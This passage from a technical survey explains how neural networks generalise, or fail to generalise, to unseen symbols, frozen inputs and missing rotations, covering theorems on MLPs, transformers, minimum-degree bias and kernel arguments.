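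Tupper and Shahriari tested this with one-hot letters and with random 26-bit patterns. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper used one-hot letters, random vectors at right angles to each other, and patterns with exactly three active bits, both in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) and in their 2021 paper. In all three studies, the researchers trained MLPs with one to three hidden layers on the words AA, BB and so on up to XX, plus 48 mismatched words without Y or Z. They repeated each experiment 40 times and averaged the ratings.

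| Encoding of each letter | Ratings of YY and ZZ compared with YZ and ZY |
|---|---|
| One-hot | no clear difference |
| Random vectors at right angles | no clear difference |
| Random 26-bit patterns | no clear difference |
| Three active bits out of 26 | higher on average |

The theorem covers the first two encodings when training uses plain gradient descent. It does not cover the other two, only one of which helped. The reason is unclear because the 2016 study also used a different training method.

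Even with three active bits, the networks did not reliably accept YY and reject YZ. This test is easier than one with a completely new symbol. The chance that a particular bit is inactive in all 24 training letters is about (23/26)^24, or 5%, so the training letters usually include every active bit in the code for Y, much as the training data for Liu and colleagues' networks included the digits of a missing number.

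Brugiapaglia and colleagues found that the encoding mattered for pictures too. They trained one network to classify handwritten digits and passed its ten output probabilities for each picture to a second network, which judged whether two pictures showed the same digit. The second network trained only on the digits 0 to 7. It generalised better to 8s and 9s when the classifier had trained for one pass through its data than when it had trained for twelve. A well-trained classifier puts nearly all the probability on one digit, so its output is almost one-hot. The poorly trained classifier's output was noisier, so its outputs for different digits overlapped more.

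Even with overlapping codes, the obstacle remains for some inputs. If the codes for the training letters leave at least two dimensions of the input space unused, there are two vectors α and β at right angles to all those codes and to each other. The theorem then applies to the inputs (α,α) and (α,β), so an MLP trained by gradient descent must rate them alike. Brugiapaglia and colleagues acknowledge that one could call these inputs invalid, since α and β do not represent letters.

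### Sharing weights

Mitchell and Bowers solved Marcus's even-number task with a convolutional network. The network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learned about copying the first four digits also applied to the fifth, and it copied every odd number correctly.

They also solved a harder task with new test words. Marcus and colleagues had found in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had listened to sequences with one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), could tell the two patterns apart in new words. Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to label 32 such sequences and tested them on four sequences of unseen words, all one-hot encoded. A fully connected network scored 45%, about chance, and a convolutional one scored 100%.

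The convolutional network's input was a grid with a row for each word and a column for each position in the sequence. For "wo fe wo", the row for "wo" contains 1, 0, 1 and the row for "fe" contains 0, 1, 0. The same weights process every row, so a detector that learns to respond to 1, 0, 1 in the row for "ga" also responds to it in the row for "wo".

This network learned which pattern goes with which label, but Mitchell and Bowers had built in the fact that the choice of word does not matter. They argue that weight sharing and rules with variables are two ways of implementing the same symmetry. If so, Marcus was right about plain networks, but fixing them does not have to involve explicit symbols.

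The theorem shows why sharing weights matters. If a network uses the same weights for a letter in either place, swapping Y and Z only in second place is no longer a mere relabelling. Swapping them in both places still is, but that turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY. The network must then rate YY the same as ZZ, and YZ the same as ZY, which is correct.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that YY and YZ still receive the same rating from recurrent networks, which multiply both letters by the same matrix C. A simple counterexample is to rate a word with letters u and v as exp(−‖Cu − Cv‖²), which is 1 when Cu and Cv are equal and smaller when they differ. This meets the theorem's conditions, yet the rating is exactly 1 for YY and lower for YZ, because the columns of C for Y and Z are different random vectors. The proof correctly shows that exchanging these columns leaves the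 distribution of C unchanged, but the rating depends on Cu and Cv together, and they are always equal for YY.

This error does not affect their experiments with recurrent networks. LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, did not separate YY from YZ when the letters were one-hot encoded. Sharing weights makes the right generalisation possible, but training may not produce it.

### What follows for commutativity

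The theorem applies to an MLP that learns an operation table from two one-hot vectors joined end to end. If two elements, g′ and h′, never appear in training, and τ exchanges them in second place only, then τ changes neither the training data nor, therefore, the distribution of trained networks. For any familiar element g, the network is exactly as likely to give matching answers to (g′,g) and (g,g′) as to (g′,g) and (g,h′). Commutativity requires a match only in the first case. Any agreement between the answers to (g′,g) and (g,g′) must come from g or from a tendency to favour certain answers, because nothing links g′ in first place to g′ in second place.

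The argument also works with one unseen element, if h′ is a spare input that the table never uses.

Suppose that k elements of a group are unseen. When g comes first, the network's answer has the same distribution whichever of the k comes second, but the k correct answers are all different. Average accuracy on these cells therefore cannot exceed 1/k. With one unseen element the limit is 100%, and a network could in principle find the answer by elimination, as in the 25-cell table.

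This argument does not apply to transformers, because they use the same embedding for g′ in both positions. The theorem therefore does not explain the weak consistency of Kvinge and colleagues' transformers.

### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) generalises the identity effect using templates, which are labelled strings that can contain wildcards. Wildcards are written as Greek letters, and each stands for a different symbol. The templates αα with label +1 and αβ with label −1 produce training examples such as AA → +1 and AB → −1, and the network must label CC and CD correctly without having seen C or D. Another pair of templates represents short programs, "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" and the same program ending in "print(β)", where the variable names should not matter.

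They proved that MLPs fail when the templates consist only of wildcards, using the same kind of symmetry argument as Brugiapaglia and colleagues. In this case, an MLP trained on any amount of data has the same average output for every string of unseen symbols. With labels +1 and −1, its expected squared error is therefore 1 or more on at least one template, which is no better than always answering 0.

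They proved that transformers can generalise to unseen symbols. Their proof uses the kernel regime, the limit in which a very wide network behaves like a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and learns no new features. The network's output for a new string x is then a weighted sum of the similarities K(x,xᵢ) between x and each training example xᵢ.

In an MLP's kernel, the similarity depends only on the number of positions at which two strings have the same symbol. CC and CD match a training string such as AB or BB in no position, so they are equally similar to every training example and get the same output. A transformer's kernel also uses comparisons within each string. These form a table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol:

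| String | First position compared with first, second | Second position compared with first, second |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CD | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The table for CC is the same as for AA or BB, whatever the letters are, so the network can group CC with them.

The theorem bounds the error on any string x that matches a template with label f\*:

|f̂(x) − f\*| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

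with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here f̂(x) is the network's output, n is the number of training examples, and C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability with which any one symbol appears among the substitutions. If the two wildcards above take symbols at random from a set of m, then ρ = m/2, and quadrupling the number of symbols halves the second term. Without enough variety among the symbols, the bound stays large however many examples there are.

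The theorem assumes a single transformer layer of unlimited width, an unusual cosine activation, and training of the last layer only. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained all the layers of small, ordinary transformers, which generalised to new variable names once they had enough data. However, they increased the number of symbols along with the number of examples, so these experiments do not separate the effect of more symbols from that of more examples.

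The transformer's architecture lets it compare symbols from the start, but it has to learn from varied examples that only the comparisons matter. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, W_K W_Qᵀ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues made comparison easier by adding aI to this matrix, where I is the identity matrix and a is one extra trainable number. The new term adds a large amount to the score when two positions hold the same symbol and close to zero otherwise. On several template tasks, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

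### Answers that are themselves unseen symbols

A network that labels CC only has to output a number. Outputting C is harder, even when the task is just to copy one symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, the rate at which a transformer's loss on an unseen symbol falls approaches zero as its embeddings get longer. Early training changes the relevant weights only along the directions of the training symbols' embeddings. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so these changes hardly affect an unseen symbol. This is close to Marcus's training independence, but it applies to directions rather than units.

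A second extra parameter per head, b, solves the copying problem. The matrix W_V W_Oᵀ determines what a head passes on, and adding bI to it lets the head pass on any symbol's vector unchanged. Since b is the same for all symbols, what the network learns by copying familiar symbols carries over to new ones. The two changes add 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million, and they slightly improved its predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text.

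Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with the reasoning written out step by step. Standard transformers failed when even one symbol was unseen, because they left it out of the reasoning or wrote a familiar symbol instead. The researchers then added separate attention heads for copying. With 9,600 different symbols in the training data, these models handled one unseen symbol well, but they failed when all the symbols were unseen, however many different symbols they had trained on.

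Part of the explanation is that the vectors of unseen symbols become almost identical during training. Let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the output vectors of two symbols that are never the correct answer. Lazić and colleagues proved that each step of gradient descent with weight decay multiplies the distance between them by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p,

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the maximum length of the vectors entering the last layer, and p is the highest probability that the network gives either symbol on any training example. As the network fits its data, p approaches zero. Once r²p is less than λ, the factor is below 1 and the two vectors draw together. In these models the output vectors also serve as the input embeddings, so the rule "if U then V" becomes hard to distinguish from "if U then U".

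Keeping all embeddings at their random starting values prevented the collapse, and the models then generalised to problems made entirely of unseen symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked when there were copying heads or enough different symbols. But the collapse cannot be the whole explanation, because most models with copying heads continued to generalise after the resets stopped at 10,000 steps, even though the vectors became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

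Fixed embeddings are a poor option for a general language model because it benefits from learning what its words have in common. Lazić and colleagues found signs of the same collapse in Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google whose vocabulary includes 99 deliberately unused symbols. In the smallest model they examined, with a billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between these symbols was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary symbols. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When the researchers trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused ones.

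## Inputs that do not matter

Irrelevant inputs pose two different problems. Suppose every training example is a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and the third bit has no effect on the answer. If the third bit takes both values in training, the data contain evidence that it has no effect, and the network has to separate that evidence from the coincidences in a limited sample. If the third bit is always +1, the data contain no such evidence. A network that ignores the bit will be right, but it might also ignore a bit that matters but stays constant in training, such as the last digit in Marcus's even-number task.

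### Irrelevant inputs that vary

Each irrelevant input adds chance correlations with the output that can mislead a learner. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that the number of examples needed to overcome them depends on whether the learner's predictions change when the training and test inputs are rotated together.

An input made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input in the same way leaves its prediction unchanged:

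L[MS](Mx) = L[S](x),

where S is the training set, x is the test input and M is the rotation. The theorem about two-letter words had a premise of the same form, with swapped letters instead of rotations.

Ng considered simple tasks with n inputs, in which the label is 1 if the first input x₁ is at least some threshold t and 0 otherwise. For any rotationally invariant learner, some task of this kind takes at least on the order of n/ε examples to learn with an error rate of ε. A rotation can turn "x₁ is at least t" into "a weighted sum of all n inputs is at least t". The learner does equally well on both tasks, so it does not benefit from only one input mattering in the first. Finding an arbitrary weighted sum of n inputs takes a number of examples proportional to n.

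Other learners need far fewer examples. Ng analysed logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with two penalties on large weights. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which does not change when the weights are rotated, so a learner with this penalty is rotationally invariant. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1, this sum is 1 if all the weight is on one input and √n if it is spread evenly over all n inputs, so the penalty favours solutions that use few inputs. With the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand inputs to a million therefore only doubles this number, whereas linear growth would multiply it by a thousand.

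Ng tested L1 and L2 penalties with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. As the number of inputs grew, the error stayed low with the L1 penalty but rose towards 50%, the rate for guessing, with the L2 penalty.

Multilayer networks trained by gradient descent are also rotationally invariant if their starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Weight decay preserves this invariance. Adam breaks it by giving each weight its own step size. Convolutional networks and transformers also break it because they process positions separately, whereas a rotation would mix them. The theorem therefore applies mainly to plain MLPs. It is also a worst-case result that guarantees one hard task for each learner, so other tasks with many irrelevant inputs may be easier.

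### Sparse parity

Even with enough data, finding the relevant inputs can take a lot of computation. The standard example is sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of k of the n bits. The other n − k bits are irrelevant, but the learner does not know which they are.

If three of 50 input bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples nearly always leave only the right one. In general, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify k relevant bits out of n.

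A nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. The product of two relevant bits and one irrelevant bit matches the answer on exactly half of all inputs, as does the product of three irrelevant bits. An algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, therefore needs on the order of n^k queries to find k relevant bits among n. Without noise, a classical method for solving linear equations is much faster, but researchers believe that even slight noise in the answers rules out any such shortcut.

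Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They trained MLPs, transformers and several less common architectures on fresh random examples. Each example had n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. In nearly every configuration, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for some choice of step size. Transformers and the smallest MLPs also needed larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, but grew more steeply for larger n.

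Most networks showed no improvement for a long time and then learned quickly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the networks were searching at random. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network received. Barak and colleagues showed that the average gradient at the start differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. They also proved that in an idealised network the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of training. A network whose accuracy is flat may therefore already have begun to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones.

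Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, proved a limit that applies beyond parity. They took a function f of n bits, added n irrelevant bits and trained a fully connected network by gradient descent with some added noise. Half the average squared error is then at least

1/2 − (γt√E · A/σ) · Stab_δ[f]^(1/4),

where t is the number of steps, E the number of connections, γ the step size, A a cap on the gradient and σ the amount of noise. Stab_δ[f], the noise stability, is the average of f(X)f(Y) when Y is a copy of X with each bit flipped with probability δ. A network that always answers 0 has an error of 1/2. For a parity of k bits the stability is (1 − 2δ)^k, so as k grows, the network needs exponentially more steps or connections before the bound allows it to do much better than that.

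The distribution of the inputs can make parity easier to learn. If +1 and −1 are equally common, no single bit is correlated with the answer. If each bit is −1 only 10% of the time, its average is μ = 0.8, and the covariance between a relevant bit and the answer is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), or about 0.23 for k = 3 relevant bits. The covariance is still zero for an irrelevant bit, so each relevant bit can be identified on its own.

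In *Generalization on the Unseen*, Abbe and colleagues used this effect to design a training schedule that starts with inputs containing few −1s and gradually adds the rest. With ordinary training, an MLP failed to learn the parity of 30 bits even with 100,000 examples, but it succeeded with the schedule. All 30 bits mattered in that experiment, so it shows that the schedule helps with long products, but does not directly show that it helps a network find a few relevant bits among many.

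### Influence and degree

Analysing inputs that never vary requires two definitions. Any function of bits that are +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

Maj(x₁,x₂,x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 3 here.

The influence of a bit is the probability, over random inputs, that flipping it changes the answer. For functions with outputs +1 and −1, it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the products that contain the bit. In the majority vote, x₁ has influence ¼ + ¼ = ½, because flipping it changes the result only when the other two bits disagree, which happens on half of all inputs. An irrelevant bit has influence 0, and every relevant bit in a parity has influence 1.

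### An input that never varies

In their 2022 study, Abbe and colleagues proposed that, of the many functions that fit the data when a bit is frozen at +1, MLPs and transformers tend to learn the one of low degree. Their example uses a bit x₁ as a pointer, which determines which two of the other bits to multiply:

f = ½(1 + x₁)x₂x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄.

If x₂ is always +1 in training, then x₂x₃ always equals x₃, which has a lower degree. The low-degree fit is therefore

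½(1 + x₁)x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄,

which does not contain x₂ at all. When x₂ becomes −1, this function still gives the answer for x₂ = +1. It is wrong whenever flipping x₂ matters, which is when x₁ = +1. Half the average squared error over all inputs is then exactly the influence of x₂, in this case ½. The researchers reported that trained MLPs and transformers follow this prediction closely.

A learner that answered 0 whenever x₂ = −1 would have half that error. So when a frozen bit has a large influence, ignoring it can be worse than answering 0. When the bit has no influence, ignoring it gives perfect results, but those results are not evidence that the network learned from the data that the bit was irrelevant.

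### The minimum-degree interpolator

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues extended the idea from single frozen bits to any set of missing inputs. An interpolator is a function that fits all the training data, and the minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the lowest degree. They break ties by comparing the sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on, which always leaves a single function.

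For example, suppose a network has to learn x₀x₁ but never sees both bits equal to −1. At least one bit is always +1, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0 throughout training. Multiplying this out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1, and the right-hand side has degree 1 instead of 2.

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
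| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

On the missing case, the low-degree function gives −3 instead of the correct value, 1. It is also commutative, so a network could learn commutativity exactly and still fail on that case. The low-degree function has three terms and the true function has one, so it is not simpler in every sense.

The reason training favours low-degree functions is clearest in a random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, and the model approximates the kernel regime. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights. Each hidden unit responds only weakly to products of many input bits, so when the input has d bits, giving a product of k bits a coefficient c adds about c²d^k to that sum.

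Ignoring constants, with 15 input bits x₀x₁ costs 15² = 225, while x₀ + x₁ − 1 costs 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. The cheapest solution is actually a mixture, with a weight α on the true function and 1 − α on the low-degree one. Minimising the total cost gives

α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)²,

which is about 0.12 for 15 bits and approaches 0 as d grows. With only two bits it is 0.56, so the extra irrelevant bits are what make the preference for low degree strong.

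The theorem applies when the function depends on a fixed number of bits and the activation function meets a technical condition. Under these conditions, a random features model converges to the minimum-degree interpolator as the number of hidden units, and then the number of input bits, goes to infinity. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not fully meet the technical condition. When x₀ was always +1, a model with ReLU learned x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₃x₄x₅ with equal coefficients, because ReLU responds unusually weakly to products of three bits.

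Abbe and colleagues also proved the result for two kinds of linear network with small starting weights, but only for linear functions with one frozen bit. The frozen bit is always +1, so its weights receive the same updates as the first layer's constant. The last layer's constant changes faster than either during training, which leaves the frozen bit with almost no effect. In Marcus's task, by contrast, the frozen digit was 0, so its weights never changed.

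The paper has no such proof for transformers, but its experiments support the same conclusion. Transformers and random features models trained on all the permitted inputs of 15 bits learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. MLPs with four hidden layers also tended towards it but kept part of the higher-degree function, and large step sizes could increase that part.

One experiment tested whether a network would apply a pattern from other parts of the same function. The target was a sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits, arranged in a circle:

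x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁.

The training data left out only the inputs in which x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all −1. It included every combination of bits for the other 14 products, but the transformer did not apply their pattern to the first product, x₀x₁x₂. It replaced that product with a degree-2 function that gives 7 instead of −1 on the missing inputs. An error of 8 on one input in eight gives an average squared error of 64/8 = 8, and the transformer's was 8.14.

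Penalising the network for changing its output when the bits were shuffled reduced the error to 0.95. The penalty used inputs from the missing region, but not their correct outputs. It applied to every shuffle, although only some shuffles leave the true function unchanged. The network had not learned the exact symmetry itself, but the inexact one supplied by the researchers still helped.

The result also depends on how attention works. In most of the experiments, every position could attend to every other. When each position could attend only to earlier ones and there were no position vectors, the outcome sometimes depended on where the relevant bits were. For the target x₀x₁, the coefficient of the true product was 0.55 when x₀ was frozen and −0.02 when x₁ was frozen. Restoring the position vectors reduced the 0.55 to 0.17.

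### A transformer that did not ignore frozen bits

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear exception. The function was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples were all 1s, and the other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. At test time, the single 0 was among the last five.

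The minimum-degree interpolator ignores any bit that never varies in training, so it would answer 1 for all of these test inputs and be wrong on the half that contain a 0. A two-layer transformer got 100% right. Zhou and colleagues note that the result does not hold for MLPs. They argue that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data, written in a language designed around what transformers compute easily, and a program that checks for a 0 anywhere in the input is very short.

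Weight sharing may account for this, as it did for Mitchell and Bowers's convolutional network. An attention head that learns to find a 0 among the first 15 bits will tend to find one among the last five too, unless it learns during training to treat those positions differently. An MLP does not share weights across positions.

But the transformers that followed the minimum-degree rule shared weights too. One difference is that all 20 bits matter in the AND task. When only two of 15 bits matter, a transformer has to learn to treat positions differently, and it can then ignore a frozen position along with the irrelevant ones. Abbe and colleagues describe the AND result as a boundary case that arises with few or no irrelevant bits. They trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one frozen at +1. It almost recovered the true function when the input had only those four bits, but the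 coefficient of the full product fell rapidly as they added irrelevant bits.

This fits the weight-sharing explanation. If a network treats all four positions alike, its answer depends only on how many bits are −1. The training inputs include every count from zero to three, and seven of the eight unseen inputs have between one and three −1s. In the AND task, every test input has at most one 0, as in training. But when the pair (−1,−1) is missing from x₀x₁, no training input has two −1s, so sharing weights cannot help, and the transformer failed even when there were few or no other bits.

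Neither study tested this explanation directly. One test would add varying irrelevant bits to the AND task while keeping the last five relevant bits frozen. If the explanation is right, accuracy on the unseen zeros should fall. Attention could also contribute, because each position in Zhou and colleagues' transformer could attend only to earlier ones.

### Inputs with more than two values

The rule becomes less reliable when inputs are not just +1 or −1. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) studies tasks such as multiplying two integers when at least one of them is always 1 in training. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 again fits all the training data, but random features models and transformers do not always learn it. Some transformers in the experiments learned functions of higher degree.

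Their simplest counterexample is a function that always equals 1, so that every input is irrelevant. The first input x₁ is always 1 in training, and each of the others takes at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolator is just the constant 1. A random features model with the activation function (1 + z)² instead converges to

⅖x₁ + ⅗.

This is correct when x₁ = 1 but gives ⅕ when x₁ = −1. Here the model's output depends on an irrelevant input that never varied, whereas the models trained on bits removed the effect of relevant inputs.

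The other irrelevant inputs cause this. When there are many of them, the network must keep its output steady as they vary in order to fit the data. This acts as an extra penalty on the weights and can outweigh the preference for low degree. Bits are a special case because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1, whereas the square of an input that takes three or more values varies.

Pushkin and colleagues found two ways to restore the rule for random features models. One is to make the random weights extremely small while keeping the number of inputs fixed. This works for any real-valued inputs if the activation function is a polynomial with no missing terms. The other is to encode the n possible values of each input as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With two values, those points are +1 and −1.

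### Changing what a transformer learns

A designer who knows which inputs interact can build that knowledge into the network. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this with an attention mask, a table M with one number for each pair of positions. They added log σ(M) to the attention scores, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Pairs that should interact started at +20, which leaves their attention almost unchanged, and the others at −20, which multiplies their relative attention by about two billionths. Training could then adjust these numbers.

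On three of Abbe and colleagues' tasks, average accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to nearly 100%:

| Function | Ordinary transformer | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁, with (−1,−1) missing | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits, with two of them never both −1 | 60% | 100% |
| Sum of 15 products around a circle | 4% | 99% |

The extra adjustable numbers did not raise accuracy by themselves. On x₀x₁, accuracy stayed at 0% when the mask started with random numbers or all zeros. The starting values also had to be large. With ±5, accuracy was still 0%, and with ±10 it averaged 59% and varied widely between runs. A fixed version of the mask averaged 80% over five runs.

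Ma and colleagues also tried to produce the same attention pattern by choosing the starting values of the ordinary attention weights. On x₀x₁, these starting values came as close to the desired pattern as the mask did, but training soon destroyed the pattern and accuracy stayed at 0%. The mask changed very little during training.

These results show that a transformer can learn the higher-degree function from the same data, but not that it can identify which function to learn. The researchers designed each mask by hand with the correct function in mind, and for the majority vote they blocked interactions that would support the low-degree solution. They acknowledge that this is "in effect an oracle assumption", since the right interactions may be unknown in other tasks.

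The mask was less successful on a fourth function, x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, where the product of all three bits was always +1 in training. It reduced the average squared error on unseen inputs from 14.98 to 5.44. Even with the mask, the network did slightly worse than always answering 0, which would give an error of 1² + 1.25² + 1.5² ≈ 4.81.

Masks also reduced the amount of data needed for arithmetic. Trained on 0.4% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, or 4,000 examples, an ordinary transformer added 1% of the remaining pairs correctly and one with a mask added 60%. When the models trained on 3% of the pairs for multiplication, the mask raised accuracy from 7% to 78%. The test pairs were new combinations of familiar digits. The addition mask linked digits in the same place in the two numbers, so the researchers had supplied part of the method.

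## Symmetries shown for some classes and not for others

A network gets no evidence about an input that never varies in training. Perin and Deny's experiment with rotated digits does provide some evidence about rotation, because the training data shows nine of the digits in every orientation with the same label, and only the tenth never appears upright.

### One missing orientation

Perin and Deny rotated images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into eight orientations 45 degrees apart. They left one orientation of one digit out of the training data, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits. They trained an MLP, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. All three networks did about as well on ordinary held-out images as on their training data, but much worse on the missing orientation. Training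 for more than 1,000 passes through the data showed no sign of grokking, a late improvement in generalisation.

Accuracy on the missing orientation rose as the researchers added more angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. But extra angles also make the test easier. With eight orientations, the training images of an incomplete 5 that are closest to upright are tilted by 45 degrees. With 36, they would be tilted by only 10 degrees and would share many pixels with an upright 5, so a network could recognise it by resemblance alone.

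The training data are also misleading because they contain no upright 5s. The rule "an upright image is never a 5" fits them just as well as "rotation never changes the digit", and every upright image of another digit trains the network to give "5" a lower score. A network could therefore fail this test because it had learned the first rule, which is true of its training set.

A smaller problem is that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. When 9 is the incomplete digit, the training set contains images that look like upright 9s but have the label 6. This affects only two of the ten digits, so it cannot explain the whole failure.

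### The kernel argument

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. It has three premises:

- Fixed similarity. The theory uses the kernel regime, as in the proof about template tasks, so training does not change how the network measures the similarity between two images.
- Similarity that depends only on the angle. For images scaled to the same overall brightness, an MLP's measure depends only on the dot product, which multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Rotating both images together leaves the dot product unchanged, apart from small effects of the pixel grid. The similarity between two orientations of one image therefore depends only on the angle between them.
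- A regular arrangement. Take one image from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, in N orientations each, and list the 2N images so that the classes alternate. In the table of similarities between them, each row is the row above shifted by one place. This holds exactly only if the two sets of images are evenly interleaved. Real digits are not, so Perin and Deny average the entries of the table to make it regular.

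A table of this kind, called circulant, can be broken down into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if the kernel easily fits labels that follow that wave. The actual labels, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, form the wave with the highest frequency, N. If one image is missing from training, the error at that image is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all frequencies. When the correct answer is 1, the network outputs 1 − ε. An error below 1 still gives the right class, while an error above 1 gives the wrong one.

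For example, suppose two digits each appear upright and upside down, which makes four images. Suppose also that the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 belongs to the highest frequency. Their inverses are 0.25, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.0625. The error is the highest frequency's inverse divided by this average, or 2/1.0625 ≈ 1.88, so the network outputs −0.88 instead of 1 and chooses the wrong class. If the 0.5 rises to 4, its inverse falls to 0.25 and the average inverse to 0.625. The error is then 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and the output is 0.6, which has the right sign.

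Working backwards from the eigenvalues gives the similarities between the images:

| Similarity of an image to | Highest-frequency eigenvalue 0.5 | Highest-frequency eigenvalue 4 |
|---|---|---|
| itself | 1.625 | 2.5 |
| the same digit, turned upside down | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| the other digit, in either orientation | 0.875 | 0 |

In the first case, each digit resembles the other digit more than it resembles itself upside down. This can happen with real images. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

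The formula shows why two changes to the data reduce the error. Moving the classes further apart raises λ_N, because images of the same digit become more alike relative to images of the other digit. Adding more angles increases the denominator. Neighbouring orientations become nearly identical, so the kernel can hardly fit labels that vary at intermediate frequencies. The eigenvalues for those frequencies approach zero, and their inverses become very large. If the classes are well separated, λ_N stays large, so the error falls.

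Both changes make the nearest images of the same digit more informative about the missing image, but neither makes the network learn the symmetry. The second digit enters the formula only as a competing class, and its full set of orientations is never used as evidence that the first digit can be rotated too. The same holds for other transformations, since Perin and Deny derive a more complicated version of the formula for any finite group.

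Some architectures do generalise perfectly to a missing shift, because their designers built in the invariance. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before the last layer is equally sensitive to a pattern wherever it appears. Every horizontally shifted copy of an image then has the same similarity to every other, at least if the image wraps around at the edges. Some eigenvalues become zero, so the average inverse becomes infinite and the error is zero. Without the averaging step, the last layer has separate weights for each position, and the same kind of network did not generalise well to missing shifts, even though its convolutional layers still share weights.

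### Networks that change their similarity measure

One objection is that real networks have finite width and learn new features, so their similarity measure changes during training and might come to treat all rotations of an image alike.

Perin and Deny checked the theory against trained networks. For pairs of digits with eight orientations each, the formula closely matched an exact calculation for infinitely wide MLPs and roughly matched the results of ordinary trained MLPs. With 13 images per class, it no longer predicted the size of the error correctly, but it still indicated which datasets would be harder. They also adapted the formula to all ten digits and compared it with an ordinary trained MLP. In both cases, accuracy on the missing orientation rose gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump that might be expected if the network had discovered the symmetry.

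Leaving the kernel regime makes a large difference for modular addition. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied MLPs with one hidden layer that squares its values, trained on the table for addition modulo p. They proved that a network in the kernel regime must be trained on at least a constant fraction of the table's p² cells to generalise. With fewer, its expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zeros.

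The proof uses the fact that one-hot encoding makes the symbols' names arbitrary, as in the theorem about unseen letters. For a learner that treats all symbols alike, the addition table is exactly as hard to learn as any version with the symbols shuffled. A kernel chosen before training therefore has to suit all the shuffled tables at once. With n training cells, it can combine only n similarity functions, and these combinations cannot approximate all the shuffled tables unless n is a sizeable share of the cells in the table.

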